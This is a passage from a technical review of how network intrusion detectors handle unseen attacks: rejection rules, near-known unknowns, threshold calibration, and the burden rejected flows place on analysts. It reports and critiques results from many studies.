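Severo and colleagues acknowledge that the new attack types do not necessarily involve new behaviour. The types may also not be new to the models, because the dataset and its documentation have been public for many years and a general model could have learned about these attacks from them. Jev also had no option to answer "unknown", so the test measures detection of unseen attacks, not open-set recognition.

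MalRAG's language model failed without retrieval, while Jev and Gemini did fairly well without examples. This is possibly because Jev and Gemini received named features and category descriptions, which a general model can connect with text it was trained on, whereas MalRAG's model received long sequences of numbers. The models and datasets also differ, and no experiment here separates these causes.

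Speed limits how such models could be used in practice. With one example per category, Jev took about 0.3 seconds per flow and cost $74 per million flows, while Gemini took 2.4 seconds and cost $1,651. At Jev's speed, a network with a million flows a day would need almost four requests running at all times. Severo and colleagues suggest using such models for a second look at alerts.

### Which results are comparable

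Studies usually test all their methods on the same flows and unknown attacks, so each study's ranking is meaningful for those attacks. Results are hard to compare across studies because almost all the test conditions differ.

| Study | Input | Unknown traffic | Mistakes allowed at the reported detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz and colleagues | Connection records | New types in known families | No detection rate |
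| Corsini and Yang | Flows | Attacks outside the three in training | 5% of known traffic |
| Wilkie and colleagues | Flows | Heartbleed and SQL injection | No detection rate for CLOSR |
| Zhang and colleagues | Flows | Four and three unnamed classes | No detection rate |
| Tran and colleagues | Packet payloads | Denial of service; Slowloris | 5% of known traffic |
| Luo and colleagues | Payloads, packet lengths and timing | Attacks from other datasets | Not fixed |
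| Severo and colleagues | Connection records | New types in known families | Differs by detector |

The AUCs of CLOSR, RPM-Net++ and ODXU don't show which method is better, because the tests differed. CLOSR and RPM-Net++ both have an AUC of 0.974 on data from the same 2017 recordings, but one had to reject a few flows from two rare attacks, and the other had to reject four unnamed classes from a different release. ODXU has an AUC of 0.745, but it held out a large attack family and worked on single packets.

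Corsini and Yang, like Tran and colleagues, let the detector reject 5% of known traffic, so their detection rates are on the same scale. That 5% includes known attacks, so it is not a false-positive rate on benign flows. Even with this looser limit, Corsini and Yang's softmax rule caught only 34% to 65% of unknown attack flows, while nearly the same rule averaged 67% with Zaro's random forest. Most of the difference must come from the classifiers, the data and the choice of unknown attacks.

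## Unknown attacks that resemble known traffic

Rejection rules work best on attacks that are very different from the detector's training data. Many unseen attacks are much closer to that data because they use the same protocols and services as ordinary traffic or older attacks. How the detector handles such an attack depends on which known class it resembles and how closely.

### What the analyst sees

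A hypothetical detector is trained on benign traffic, denial of service and port scans, and rejects a flow if its highest class probability is below 0.8. The table shows three invented flows, each from an unseen attack.

| Position of the flow | Benign | Denial of service | Port scan | Output | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to denial of service | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | "Denial of service" | An alert with the wrong label |
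| Close to benign traffic | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | "Benign" | Nothing |
| Between the two | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.04 | "Unknown" | A flow to investigate, without a label |

Mistaking an unknown attack for a known one can do harm, because an analyst who receives a denial-of-service alert will check whether the server is overloaded and may close the case if it is not. But someone can still review the alert later. If the detector labels the attack benign, there is no alert to review unless another system detects it.

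Bouke and colleagues saw this second outcome with unseen Infiltration and botnet traffic. They suggest that the Infiltration attack imitates ordinary web sessions and that the botnet contacts its controller too rarely to stand out. This is a plausible explanation after the fact, not a measurement of how close those flows were to benign ones.

Rejection is most valuable for flows that fall between benign traffic and an attack. A closed-set classifier would have labeled the third flow in the table benign and missed the attack, but rejection lets an analyst examine the flow. For a flow that falls between two attack families, the classifier would have raised an alert anyway, so rejection only removes a label that was probably wrong.

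A near-known unknown is an input from an unknown class that lies close to a known class in the model's representation. A detector's ability to reject such an input depends heavily on whether it lies at the edge of the known class or in the middle.

### Near the boundary or deep inside a class

Suppose a detector uses a single feature *x*. Benign flows cluster symmetrically around −2 and denial-of-service flows around 2. The detector computes the probability of denial of service as 1 / (1 + exp(−2*x*)) and rejects a flow if neither class's probability reaches 0.9.

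An unseen attack at −0.2 lies near the boundary. Benign is the more probable class, at 0.60, so a closed-set classifier would miss the attack. This detector rejects it, along with everything else between −1.1 and 1.1. Few known flows lie in that range, so the rule wrongly rejects few of them.

An unseen attack at −2 lies in the middle of the benign cluster and gets a benign probability of 0.98. A threshold just above 0.98 would reject the attack, but it would also reject the benign flows between −2 and the boundary, which are about half of all benign traffic. A distance rule would have to reject practically every benign flow to reject this attack, because the attack is at distance 0 from the benign centre.

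The classifier's probability measures how clearly a flow falls on one side of the decision boundary. An unknown attack that falls deep inside a known class gets a high probability, so a rule that rejects low-confidence flows does not reject it.

A classifier can assign high confidence to a flow far from its training data, so high confidence alone does not show that the flow resembles known traffic. A distance rule would catch such a flow. Heartbleed may have been one of these cases for the plain network in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, while SQL injection lay closer to ordinary browsing.

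In *Open-World Darknet Traffic Recognition Under Leave-One-Service-Out Evaluation*, Saleem, Islam and Islam (2026) found both situations in traffic recorded from four anonymity networks, which hide who is communicating with whom. For each network, they trained a random forest and XGBoost on every type of service except one, such as browsing, chat or video, and then tested them on traffic that included the missing type. The unknown traffic in these tests came from ordinary services rather than attacks.

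| Network | Unknown service | Most common label | Share with that label | Mean confidence | Gain from rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeNet | Video | Browsing | 88% | 98% | 2.7 points |
| ZeroNet | Audio | Chat | 89% | 92% | 3.2 points |
| I2P | File sharing | File transfer | 83% | 93% | 0.0 points |
| Tor | File sharing | Video | 55% | 68% | 8.5 points |
| Tor | Voice calls | Chat | 40% | 68% | 8.5 points |

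The last column shows how much XGBoost's macro F1 score rose when the model could reject low-probability flows, averaged over all the services held out on each network. On FreeNet, video traffic falls well within the browsing class, and rejection barely helps. On Tor, the median confidence was 97% for known services and 68% for unknown ones, so a confidence threshold can partly separate them, but rejection recovered only 8.5 of the 22 points that XGBoost lost when unknown services appeared.

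The pattern is what we would expect from the geometry, but four networks are too few to establish a firm relationship, and the gains are for whole networks, not the individual services in the table.

### Why different inputs can look alike to a network

An unknown input can be assigned to a known class for two reasons. Its features may match those of known inputs, and Fang and colleagues' analysis of overlap implies that no rule using only those features can then separate them. Or its features may differ, but the neural network has discarded the difference.

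Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, studied the second possibility with images. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. The training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats, and the embeddings of the two overlapped heavily. A Mahalanobis distance rule separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

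Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem lies in the embedding and how much in the detection rule. They took networks trained on 1,000 kinds of object and fitted a separate linear classifier to embeddings of both known and unknown images. No real detector could do this, because it requires examples of the unknown classes. Even with those examples, the classifier could not fully separate the harder unknown images from the known ones. They treat the remaining error as a limit that no rule based on those embeddings can beat.

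The distance rule also fell short of that limit, because it weighted many unhelpful directions in the embedding. Keeping only the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set of unknown images worsened detection of other sets, and a researcher cannot choose them without knowing the unknown inputs in advance.

Li and colleagues conclude that these methods do not measure whether an input belongs to a new class. A distance rule measures whether the input has unusual features, and a probability rule measures whether the network's choice among known classes is uncertain. The paper's evidence comes entirely from images, but the mechanism should also apply to traffic whenever known classes can be separated with only some of the features.

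### Held-out families in VX-One

Santillana tested how a small neural network called VX-One, published in October 2026, handles unseen attacks. One output scores how likely a flow is to be an attack. Another assigns the flow a class, or labels it unknown if no class reaches a probability of 0.5. The separate outputs make it possible to check both whether the network detected an attack and whether it identified the attack as new.

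The next table shows the results on UNSW-NB15 when each attack family in turn was left out of training. AUROC and the false-positive rate are for the attack score, and the last column is for the predicted class.

| Held-out family | Test flows | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Rejected as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 677 | 0.999 | 0.02% | 92.3% |
| Backdoors | 583 | 0.999 | 0.3% | 63.5% |
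| Generic | 18,871 | 0.996 | 1.3% | 50.0% |
| DoS | 4,089 | 0.994 | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Worms | 44 | 0.987 | 6.4% | 22.7% |
| Shellcode | 378 | 0.969 | 13.1% | 41.8% |
| Exploits | 11,132 | 0.955 | 41.8% | 8.2% |
| Reconnaissance | 3,496 | 0.952 | 17.8% | 28.2% |
| Fuzzers | 6,062 | 0.852 | 39.0% | 28.4% |

Detection was good for most families, although catching 95% of Exploits or Fuzzers would require flagging around two fifths of benign traffic. Recognising an attack as new was less reliable. VX-One ranked unseen DoS flows above nearly all benign ones but rejected fewer than 3% of them as unknown, so it probably labelled most of them as another attack.

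The remaining-lifetime artefact in this dataset may partly explain these results. VX-One also performed similarly to the other models, with a median AUROC over the nine families of 0.987, compared with 0.991 for a plain neural network, 0.974 for XGBoost and 0.962 for a random forest.

Santillana split CIC-IDS2017 at random and held out seven families. The table leaves out two of them, which had only one and five test flows.

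| Held-out family | Test flows | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Rejected as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web attacks | 327 | 0.979 | 15.5% | 0% |
| Password guessing | 2,076 | 0.967 | 7.8% | 0.05% |
| All denial of service | 57,103 | 0.852 | 33.9% | 0% |
| Botnet | 295 | 0.750 | 40.4% | 0% |
| Reconnaissance (port scans) | 23,840 | 0.426 | 86.9% | 0% |

Denial of service was harder to detect here than in Zaro's test, perhaps because Santillana removed the single-machine and distributed kinds together, so the training data contained no related floods. For port scans the AUROC was below 0.5, so VX-One scored the typical scan as slightly less suspicious than the typical benign flow.

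The two datasets produced different kinds of failure. With the threshold at 0.5, the average over the held-out families was as follows.

| Dataset | Rejected as unknown | Labelled as another attack | Labelled benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 37.5% | 55.0% | 7.5% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | About 0% | 5.5% | 94.5% |

An analyst who followed the class labels would usually get an alert with the wrong attack name on UNSW-NB15 and no alert on CIC-IDS2017. Both rows weight every attack family equally, so in the second row each of the two tiny families counts as much as denial of service, which has 57,103 flows.

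### Raising the threshold

Santillana then varied the rejection threshold from 0.05 to 0.99 without retraining. Raising it worked on UNSW-NB15, where VX-One at 0.99 rejected 97.3% of the unseen flows and labeled only 0.66% as another attack. The sweep covers only flows from held-out families, so it does not show how much known traffic the same threshold would reject.

On CIC-IDS2017, even the strictest threshold, 0.99, rejected only 17.8% of unseen flows on average. The figure of about 94% labelled benign therefore applies when the detector rejects almost nothing, and at the strictest threshold the share is at most 82%. The network classified most of these attacks as benign with high confidence. In five of the seven families, the median highest probability was at least 0.999, and for port scans it was 1.000 to three decimal places. The gap between the two highest probabilities had the same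 median, so a rule based on that gap would have failed too.

The type of model mattered only on UNSW-NB15, where the random forest rejected a median of 80% of unseen flows and labelled 14% as another attack, while XGBoost rejected 40% and mislabelled 53%. On CIC-IDS2017, the tree models, like VX-One, rejected almost none of the unseen flows at a threshold of 0.5 and labelled them benign.

### Whether the failure on port scans is structural

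Santillana calls VX-One's failure to detect port scans structural, and argues that in the 77 flow features such scans "look exactly like a benign port-touching client". If the features themselves did not distinguish the two, no model that uses them could do much better. Two results in the same paper are evidence against this claim.

XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.830 on port scans with the same features, the same split and no scans in training. When Santillana added labeled port scans back to VX-One's training data, the model's AUROC on them rose from 0.426 to 0.991. If port scans were indistinguishable from a share *s* of benign flows, no score could have an AUROC above 1 − *s*/2, so 0.991 limits *s* to about 2%.

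Whether port scans stand out depends heavily on how a model measures distance. Zaro tested two anomaly detectors, an isolation forest and an autoencoder, and measured an AUROC of 0.97 on port scans for both, although on a different release of the dataset. Santillana's own benign-only detector, which uses Mahalanobis distance from normal traffic, had AUROCs of only 0.00 to 0.57 across the held-out families.

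The failure therefore comes from this network and its training, not from flow features in general. It may even be specific to a single training run, because Santillana trained VX-One only once for each held-out family, and Zaro's random forest gave very different results on unseen port scans from one seed to another.

A weaker version of Santillana's claim still holds. The retrained network had seen labelled port scans, so its score of 0.991 shows that the features contain the necessary information, but not that a detector could have found it before seeing those examples. A high AUROC also does not guarantee detection at a usable threshold. Santillana also argues that reconnaissance is a pattern across many flows, and that a slow scan may become visible only when a system counts how many targets one machine contacts over time. This is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it because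 each flow was evaluated separately.

### What labelled examples of the new attack changed

The retraining simulates an operator learning about a new attack family some time after it appears. Santillana added the family's flows to the training data without a class of their own, and trained VX-One to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for these flows. This should push the highest probability below the threshold.

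| Average over held-out families | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15: rejected as unknown | 37.5% | 87.9% |
| UNSW-NB15: labelled as another attack | 55.0% | 9.2% |
| UNSW-NB15: labelled benign | 7.5% | 2.9% |
| CIC-IDS2017: rejected as unknown | 0% | 0% |
| CIC-IDS2017: AUROC of the attack score | 0.783 | 0.969 |

On UNSW-NB15, retraining lowered the macro F1 score on known families by less than one point on average. The gain in rejection rate came from the real examples. When Santillana replaced them with known flows plus random noise, the rate was 35.4%, about the same as without retraining.

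On CIC-IDS2017, retraining fixed VX-One's detection but not its rejection. The model's attack score ranked port scans above almost all benign traffic, but it still labelled nearly all the unseen flows benign, so retraining would not have helped an operator who relied on the class labels.

That zero needs some caution because an earlier analysis of the retrained network's outputs suggested 94% rejection. Santillana dismisses the earlier figure as an artefact because the analysis left out a correction for the class weights used in training. But such a large change from one correction suggests that the conversion from scores to probabilities contributed to the confident "benign" labels, and that the resemblance between the flows doesn't fully explain them.

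### High-confidence unknowns in images

An average over all unknown inputs can hide the ones that a classifier accepts most confidently. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, proposed a measure for these in May 2026. They worked only with photographs, such as birds of unknown species that resemble known ones. Their high-confidence false known acceptance rate is

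The acceptance rate for unknown inputs with a class probability of at least 0.9 is the fraction of those inputs that the system accepts.

Suppose a system receives 1,000 unknown inputs, and the classifier gives 200 of them a probability of at least 0.9. If the system accepts 150 of those 200 and 50 of the other 800, it accepts 20% of unknown inputs overall but 75% of the high-confidence ones. In one test on birds, the system accepted 16% of unknown inputs overall and 44% of the high-confidence ones.

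Chen and colleagues then asked whether a better image encoder, the network that turns a picture into an embedding, would solve the problem. They compared ResNet50 with the newer and stronger DINOv2 on photographs of 50 known and 50 unknown aircraft types.

| Encoder | Rejection rule | Known inputs accepted with the right label | High-confidence unknowns accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Maximum softmax probability | 10.1% | 48.4% |
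| DINOv2 | Maximum softmax probability | 49.5% | 86.9% |
| ResNet50 | Energy score | 20.4% | 92.8% |
| DINOv2 | Energy score | 66.7% | 98.2% |

The stronger encoder recognised known aircraft much better, and the rate rose from 0.484 to 0.869 with the softmax rule. Chen and colleagues conclude that better features can amplify the risk. The comparison supports only the weaker conclusion that better features do not remove the risk. The ResNet50 system accepted so few known aircraft correctly that it may have rejected more aircraft overall, both known and unknown, and the set of high-confidence unknowns also changes with the encoder.

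The measure also heavily penalizes the softmax rule by construction. If the rejection threshold is 0.9 or lower, the rule accepts every unknown input whose softmax probability is at least 0.9, so its rate is 100% regardless of the data.

### A check on the predicted class

Chen and colleagues propose a method called EGUR-A, which checks whether the class that the classifier proposes has enough evidence to accept the input. It makes four comparisons in the embedding space:

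- how far the input is from the nearest training examples of the proposed class
- whether those examples are clearly closer than the examples of any other class
- what share of the input's nearest neighbours belong to the proposed class
- whether the centre of the proposed class is clearly closer than any other centre

Each comparison gives a strength between 0 and 1, and the local risk is 1 minus the weakest strength, because being close to one class should not make up for having neighbours from several others. Strengths of 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.5 give a local risk of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. EGUR-A also computes a residual risk, which measures how much of the embedding lies outside the main directions in which known inputs vary. It rejects the input if a weighted average of the two risks exceeds a threshold. With a residual risk of 0.3 and a weight of 0.6 on the local risk, the average is 0.6 × 0.9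 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. The method sets the weight and the threshold from known inputs alone.

For a fair comparison, Chen and colleagues adjusted the other rules until each rejected the same share of known inputs. ViM, an earlier rule, relies on the residual.

| Images | Known inputs rejected | High-confidence unknowns accepted: softmax | ViM | EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41.1% | 26.1% | 24.6% | 19.8% |
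| Aircraft | 69.8% | 32.6% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| Hard ImageNet classes | 23.8% | 84.7% | 36.0% | 33.6% |

EGUR-A did best on all three, but only slightly better than ViM, and it rejected many known inputs. On aircraft, it rejected 70% of known inputs and correctly labelled only 27%. Making the softmax threshold equally strict would have produced about two thirds of the fall from 86.9% to 7.1%. ViM also accepted slightly fewer aircraft unknowns overall, 7.8% against 8.8%, so EGUR-A's advantage on aircraft is limited to the confident mistakes it was designed to catch.

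These rejection rates are too high for a working network detector. On a network that carries a million known flows a day, rejecting even 24% of them would mean 240,000 rejected flows a day. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that EGUR-A cannot separate unknown inputs from a known class that they fully overlap in the embedding.

*VAEMax* (Qiu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea earlier to network flows. It first classifies each flow with OpenMax, which rejects some unknown attacks and assigns the remaining flows to known classes. It then passes each accepted flow to an autoencoder trained only on the assigned class, and rejects the flow if its reconstruction error is higher than that of 96% of the class's training flows.

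Qiu and colleagues report better results than their baselines on CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They had to weaken OpenMax's adjustment of the class scores because the original adjustment labelled every flow unknown. So a rule that works on images may need substantial changes to work on traffic.

### Separating the known classes more widely

Training a network to keep its classes compact and far apart may make it worse at detecting near-known unknowns, which lie close to known classes. Sharma, Saini and Behl found signs of this in encrypted traffic from a commercial 5G network (*The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, November 2026). They held out three applications: Microsoft Teams, the game Teamfight Tactics and the game-streaming service GeForce Now. The results are not direct evidence about attacks.

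They first compared four rejection rules on the same embeddings, averaged over 15 training runs.

| Rejection rule | AUROC | Unknown flows accepted when 95% of known flows are accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.935 | 32.8% |
| Distance to class centres | 0.929 | 35.9% |
| Energy score | 0.896 | 36.1% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.855 | 55.9% |

The distance rules clearly beat the softmax rule, but the energy score did about as well as distance to class centres at this operating point. This suggests that part of the softmax rule's weakness comes from converting scores to probabilities. Even the best rule accepted a third of the unknown flows.

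Sharma and colleagues found that the distance rules rejected unknown flows better without contrastive training and related objectives that spread the classes apart. They had expected these objectives to help. When they removed them, AUROC rose from 0.919 to 0.949 and the share of unknown flows accepted fell from 34.1% to 25.2%.

To explain the improvement, they measured class separation in five versions of the network. Separation is the average cosine similarity between flows of the same class minus the average between flows of different classes. Its correlation with AUROC was −0.88, so the versions that separated known classes most tended to be worst at rejecting unknown applications.

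Their explanation is that spreading the known classes apart covers more of the embedding space, so an unknown flow is more likely to land near one of them. Keeping the classes closer together leaves more empty space, where a distance rule can recognise a flow as new.

The evidence for this is weak. There were only five versions, the correlations were at the edge of statistical significance, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the versions differed in more than their separation. Each recording in this collection also contains only one application, so a new application always came from a separate recording, and the rules may have partly detected differences between recordings rather than between applications.

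The finding also seems to conflict with Corsini and Yang's result that a nearest-neighbour rule rejected more unknown attacks when the network had learned to tell known attacks apart. The two findings may be compatible, because learning to distinguish more classes can force a network to keep features it would otherwise discard, which addresses the problem Li and colleagues describe, but pushing the same classes further apart does not necessarily add information. No experiment here tests both effects together.

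### Learning from the first unknown inputs

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, first reject the obvious unknowns, then use them as training examples for deciding on the harder inputs near a boundary.

The initial score comes from adding random noise to the parameters of a trained classifier. They make several noisy copies and measure how far the copies' average prediction departs from the original one. In their tests, predictions for known inputs usually changed more than those for unknown inputs. They argue that the noise disturbs what the network has learned about known classes, while its effects on unknown inputs tend to cancel out. A low score therefore counts as a sign that an input is unknown. Where the classes overlap, so do the scores, which is why the method continues:

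1. Reject every input whose score is at or below a threshold.
2. Train a statistical classifier to separate the original training data from the rejected inputs. Apply it to the remaining inputs and reject those that it calls unknown.
3. Add the newly rejected inputs to the unknown examples, train a decision tree in the same way, and apply it to what is left.
4. Give every input that remains the label from the original classifier.

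Steps 2 and 3 deal with boundary cases. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three datasets of industrial-control traffic, randomly choosing half of the classes in each as unknown.

| | SCADA | GAS | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the noise score only | 72.0% | 73.0% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy with the statistical classifier added | 78.9% | 93.4% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy with the decision tree added | 99.96% | 82.4% | 99.7% |
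| Accuracy with both | 99.96% | 95.3% | 99.7% |
| Unknown inputs rejected with both | 100% | 88.7% | 100% |
| Unknown inputs rejected by OpenMax | 79.7% | 53.7% | 48.7% |

Accuracy counts both correct labels for known inputs and correct rejections of unknown ones. On ELECTRA, the two stages added nothing because the noise score was already enough. On SCADA, the decision tree alone produced all of the improvement. Both stages were necessary only on GAS, where the method still missed about one in nine unknown inputs.

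These results are not comparable with those of a detector that must classify each flow as it arrives. Unlike OpenMax, the method trains on the test inputs it has just rejected, so it needs a batch of traffic that already contains the new attack. Zhao and colleagues also chose the threshold and other settings for each dataset using validation data that included a fifth of the samples from the unknown classes, so these classes were not entirely new to the method.

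The approach suits attacks in which only some flows stand out, because the later stages can learn from those flows to recognise the rest. If the first step wrongly rejects benign flows, they become examples of "unknown" traffic, and the later stages may reject more flows like them. If an attack lies wholly inside the benign class, the first step may not reject any of its flows, which would leave the later stages with no examples of it to learn from.

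## Choosing a rejection threshold and handling rejected traffic

An operator has to choose a rejection threshold before an unseen attack arrives, so they can use only known traffic to set it. The threshold determines how much traffic analysts must review, and whether the detector ever learns the new attack depends on the analysts' decisions.

### What known traffic can guarantee

Designers usually score some known flows and set the threshold at a value that only a small share of them exceed. *A Joint Reconstruction-Triplet Loss Autoencoder Approach Towards Unseen Attack Detection* (2025), which concerns connected-vehicle networks, uses the 99th percentile of the reconstruction error on benign training flows. Because an autoencoder usually reconstructs its training flows better than new ones, more than 1% of new benign flows may exceed this threshold.

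Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use held-out flows instead, which allows a precise guarantee. For a new flow and *n* held-out calibration flows, they compute

*p* = (1 + number of calibration flows that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1).

With 999 calibration flows, a detector that rejects flows with *p* ≤ 0.01 will reject a new flow if at most nine calibration flows score at least as high. If the new flow comes from the same distribution as the calibration flows, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten and being wrongly rejected.

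That 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, but an operator has only one. For 90% of sets of this size, the true rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.6%. Bates and colleagues also give a stricter version that holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, though it may detect fewer outliers.

Neither version gives any guarantee about unseen attacks. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) assumes that inliers follow the calibration distribution and allows outliers to follow any distribution. A program that gave every flow a random score would satisfy the guarantee by rejecting 1% of known flows, but it would also reject only 1% of attacks. A better score might reject every flow of one new attack family and none of another at the same threshold.

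The guarantee also fails when known traffic changes, as in Zaro's temporal split, where the false-positive rate rose above its 1% target. Attacks mislabelled as benign in the calibration data can also set the threshold too high. If 20 of 1,000 calibration flows are mislabelled attacks and have the highest scores, a threshold that rejects the top 1% falls among those attacks. It then rejects almost no benign traffic but misses many similar attacks. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports this pattern in experiments, and adds that contamination can raise the rate of mistaken rejection if the hidden outliers score lower than normal data.

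### How unstable a threshold can be

Some detectors place the threshold at the highest score in the validation data. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, point out that this lets the size of the validation set decide the false-alarm rate. If validation and test data come from the same distribution, the expected number of false alarms is

benign test items / (validation items + 1).

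A million test items would produce about ten false alarms if the threshold were set on 100,000 validation items, and about 1,000 false alarms if it were set on 1,000 items. In one experiment, using less validation data raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464 with no change to the model. The detectors in that experiment monitor processes and files on a computer, but the same calculation applies to network flows.

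Zhao and Hassan (2026), in *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, found similar instability in network detectors. Argus and Euler set their thresholds from a random sample of training events. Over ten random seeds, Euler's detection rate on one dataset varied by 70 percentage points. A third detector, Pikachu, set its threshold using the same labelled traffic it was tested on. When Zhao and Hassan instead set the threshold using traffic from an earlier period, the share of attack campaigns Pikachu detected on one dataset fell from 59.6% to zero.

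### Chow's rule

A percentile limits mistakes on known traffic but ignores what they cost. C. K. Chow's rule, published in 1970, starts from the costs. Let a wrong label cost 1, a correct label 0 and a rejection *c*. If the highest class probability is *p*, accepting the label has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, so the rule is to reject when

*p* < 1 − *c*.

At a rejection cost of 0.1, the threshold is 0.9. Accepting a flow with a probability of 0.85 has an expected cost of 0.15, so the classifier rejects it. But it accepts an unknown flow that gets 0.94 for benign, because the apparent cost is 0.06. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the exact probability does not matter once it is past the threshold. At a rejection cost of 0.2, for example, a classifier accepts flows with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 alike.

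The rule is optimal when the probabilities are correct and every input belongs to a known class. An unseen attack breaks the second condition. Suppose half of all flows with certain features come from an unseen attack, and 94% of the other half are benign. A classifier that has learned the known classes perfectly assigns benign a probability of 0.94, but that label is right for only 47% of these flows. At a rejection cost of 0.1, rejecting these flows is better once unseen attacks exceed about 4% of them.

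Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule for this situation. It rejects an input when

(1 − *a* − *b*) × (1 − *p*) + *b* × (density of unknown inputs / density of known inputs) > *a*,

where *a* is the cost of rejecting a known input and *b* the cost of accepting an unknown one. With *b* = 0, this reduces to Chow's rule. Otherwise it requires the density of unknown inputs at that point, which known traffic cannot supply. Narasimhan and colleagues also prove that there are cases where a threshold on the highest probability disagrees with the best rule wherever the operator sets it.

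Unequal losses can change the best decision even for known classes. Suppose a flow has probabilities of 0.55 for benign, 0.40 for denial of service and 0.05 for port scanning, and rejection has a loss of 0.5. If every error has a loss of 1, Chow's rule accepts "benign", because the expected loss is only 0.45. If calling a denial-of-service flow benign has a loss of 3 instead, the expected loss of accepting that label rises to 3 × 0.40 + 0.05 = 1.25, and rejection is much better. On UNSW-NB15 validation data, Santillana found that tripling the loss for a missed attack changed the best decision for 13% of flows, always from accepting a label to rejecting the flow.

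### What a higher rejection rate gains and costs

In *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic*, Meiri, Dubin and colleagues (2025) measured how results change as a detector rejects more traffic. They trained a small neural network on the sizes and directions of each flow's first 100 packets. One task was to separate benign traffic from malware, with malware from another collection as the unknown traffic. The other was to identify eight applications, with benign traffic as the unknown traffic.

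One study compared ODIN with GradBP, which calculates how much a flow would change the neural network if the network were trained on it, and rejects flows that would change it a lot. The true detection rate is the share of unknown flows rejected, and the false detection rate is the share of known flows rejected.

| Task and method | Measure | 10% of traffic rejected | 30% rejected | 50% rejected |
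|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, ODIN | True detection rate | 31% | 66% | 75% |
| | False detection rate | 3% | 18% | 41% |
| Malware, GradBP | True detection rate | 30% | 82% | 98% |
| | False detection rate | 3% | 12% | 33% |
| Applications, ODIN | True detection rate | 21% | 70% | 92% |
| | False detection rate | 7% | 20% | 39% |
| Applications, GradBP | True detection rate | 20% | 59% | 84% |
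| | False detection rate | 7% | 22% | 41% |

Meiri and colleagues say that raising the threshold from 10% to 30% adds up to 50 points in true detections and fewer than 10 in false ones. Only GradBP's result on the malware task fits that summary. On the same task, ODIN gained 35 points in true detections but added 15 in false ones. The two methods performed almost identically at 10%, and neither was better on both tasks at 30%, so comparing them at a single threshold would have missed most of the difference between them.

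The reported rates imply that about a quarter of the malware test traffic was unknown. Raising ODIN's rejection rate from 10% to 30% therefore rejected roughly 90 more unknown flows and 110 more known ones per 1,000 flows. At the same rates, on a network with 100 unseen attack flows among a million, this change would reject 35 more attack flows and mistakenly reject 150,000 more known flows. With GradBP, it would reject 52 more attack flows and mistakenly reject 90,000 more known ones. The unknown malware came from a different collection, which may also have made it easier to detect than new malware on the same network.

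Unknown malware that is not rejected can still raise an alert if the network classifies it as malware. Nearly all the unknown malware that ODIN failed to reject was classified as benign, so it would have raised no alert. At a 30% rejection rate, GradBP failed to reject 362 unknown flows, but the network classified only 193 of them as benign. It classified the other 169 as malware, so an operator would still have received alerts for them.

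### How much analysts can review

Rejected flows usually go to a security operations centre, a team that investigates alerts from many tools. These teams already sort through many irrelevant alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large centre where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

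Researchers disagree about how much false alerts trouble analysts. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reviews studies that link burnout to workload, poor support from management and the volume of false alerts, but also cites one in which practitioners did not consider false alerts a primary problem. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, argue that alarms analysts can interpret would reduce burnout and improve decisions. The label "unknown" alone gives an analyst little to interpret, so a rejected flow is more useful if the detector also reports which known class was closest and which features were unusual.

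Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejection, but *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes how high alert volumes and time pressure make analysts less attentive and less consistent. The thousandth rejected flow of the day therefore does more harm than the first, because it also worsens the review of the others.

An operator can instead set the threshold by how many mistaken rejections analysts can review. If they can review 200 a day on a network with a million known flows a day, the detector may reject only 0.02% of known traffic. The smallest possible *p* from *n* calibration flows is 1/(*n* + 1), so a threshold this low requires at least 4,999 calibration flows. The 0.02% limit is also 1/150 of the lowest false detection rate in the malware task above, and the detection rate at that limit would probably be well below 30%.

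### From rejected flows to a retrained model

After software groups similar rejected flows into cases, an analyst decides whether each case is harmless new traffic, a known attack the detector failed to recognise, or a new attack. The team adds the labelled flows to the training data, retrains the model and recalibrates the threshold, because the old threshold was set using the old model's scores.

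Lian and Guerra-Manzanares (2026), in *MI2DAS*, built a system around this loop for industrial networks of sensors and controllers. Devices at the edge of the network do the first three steps, and a central server does the fourth:

1. Separate normal traffic from suspected attacks, with a model trained on normal traffic.
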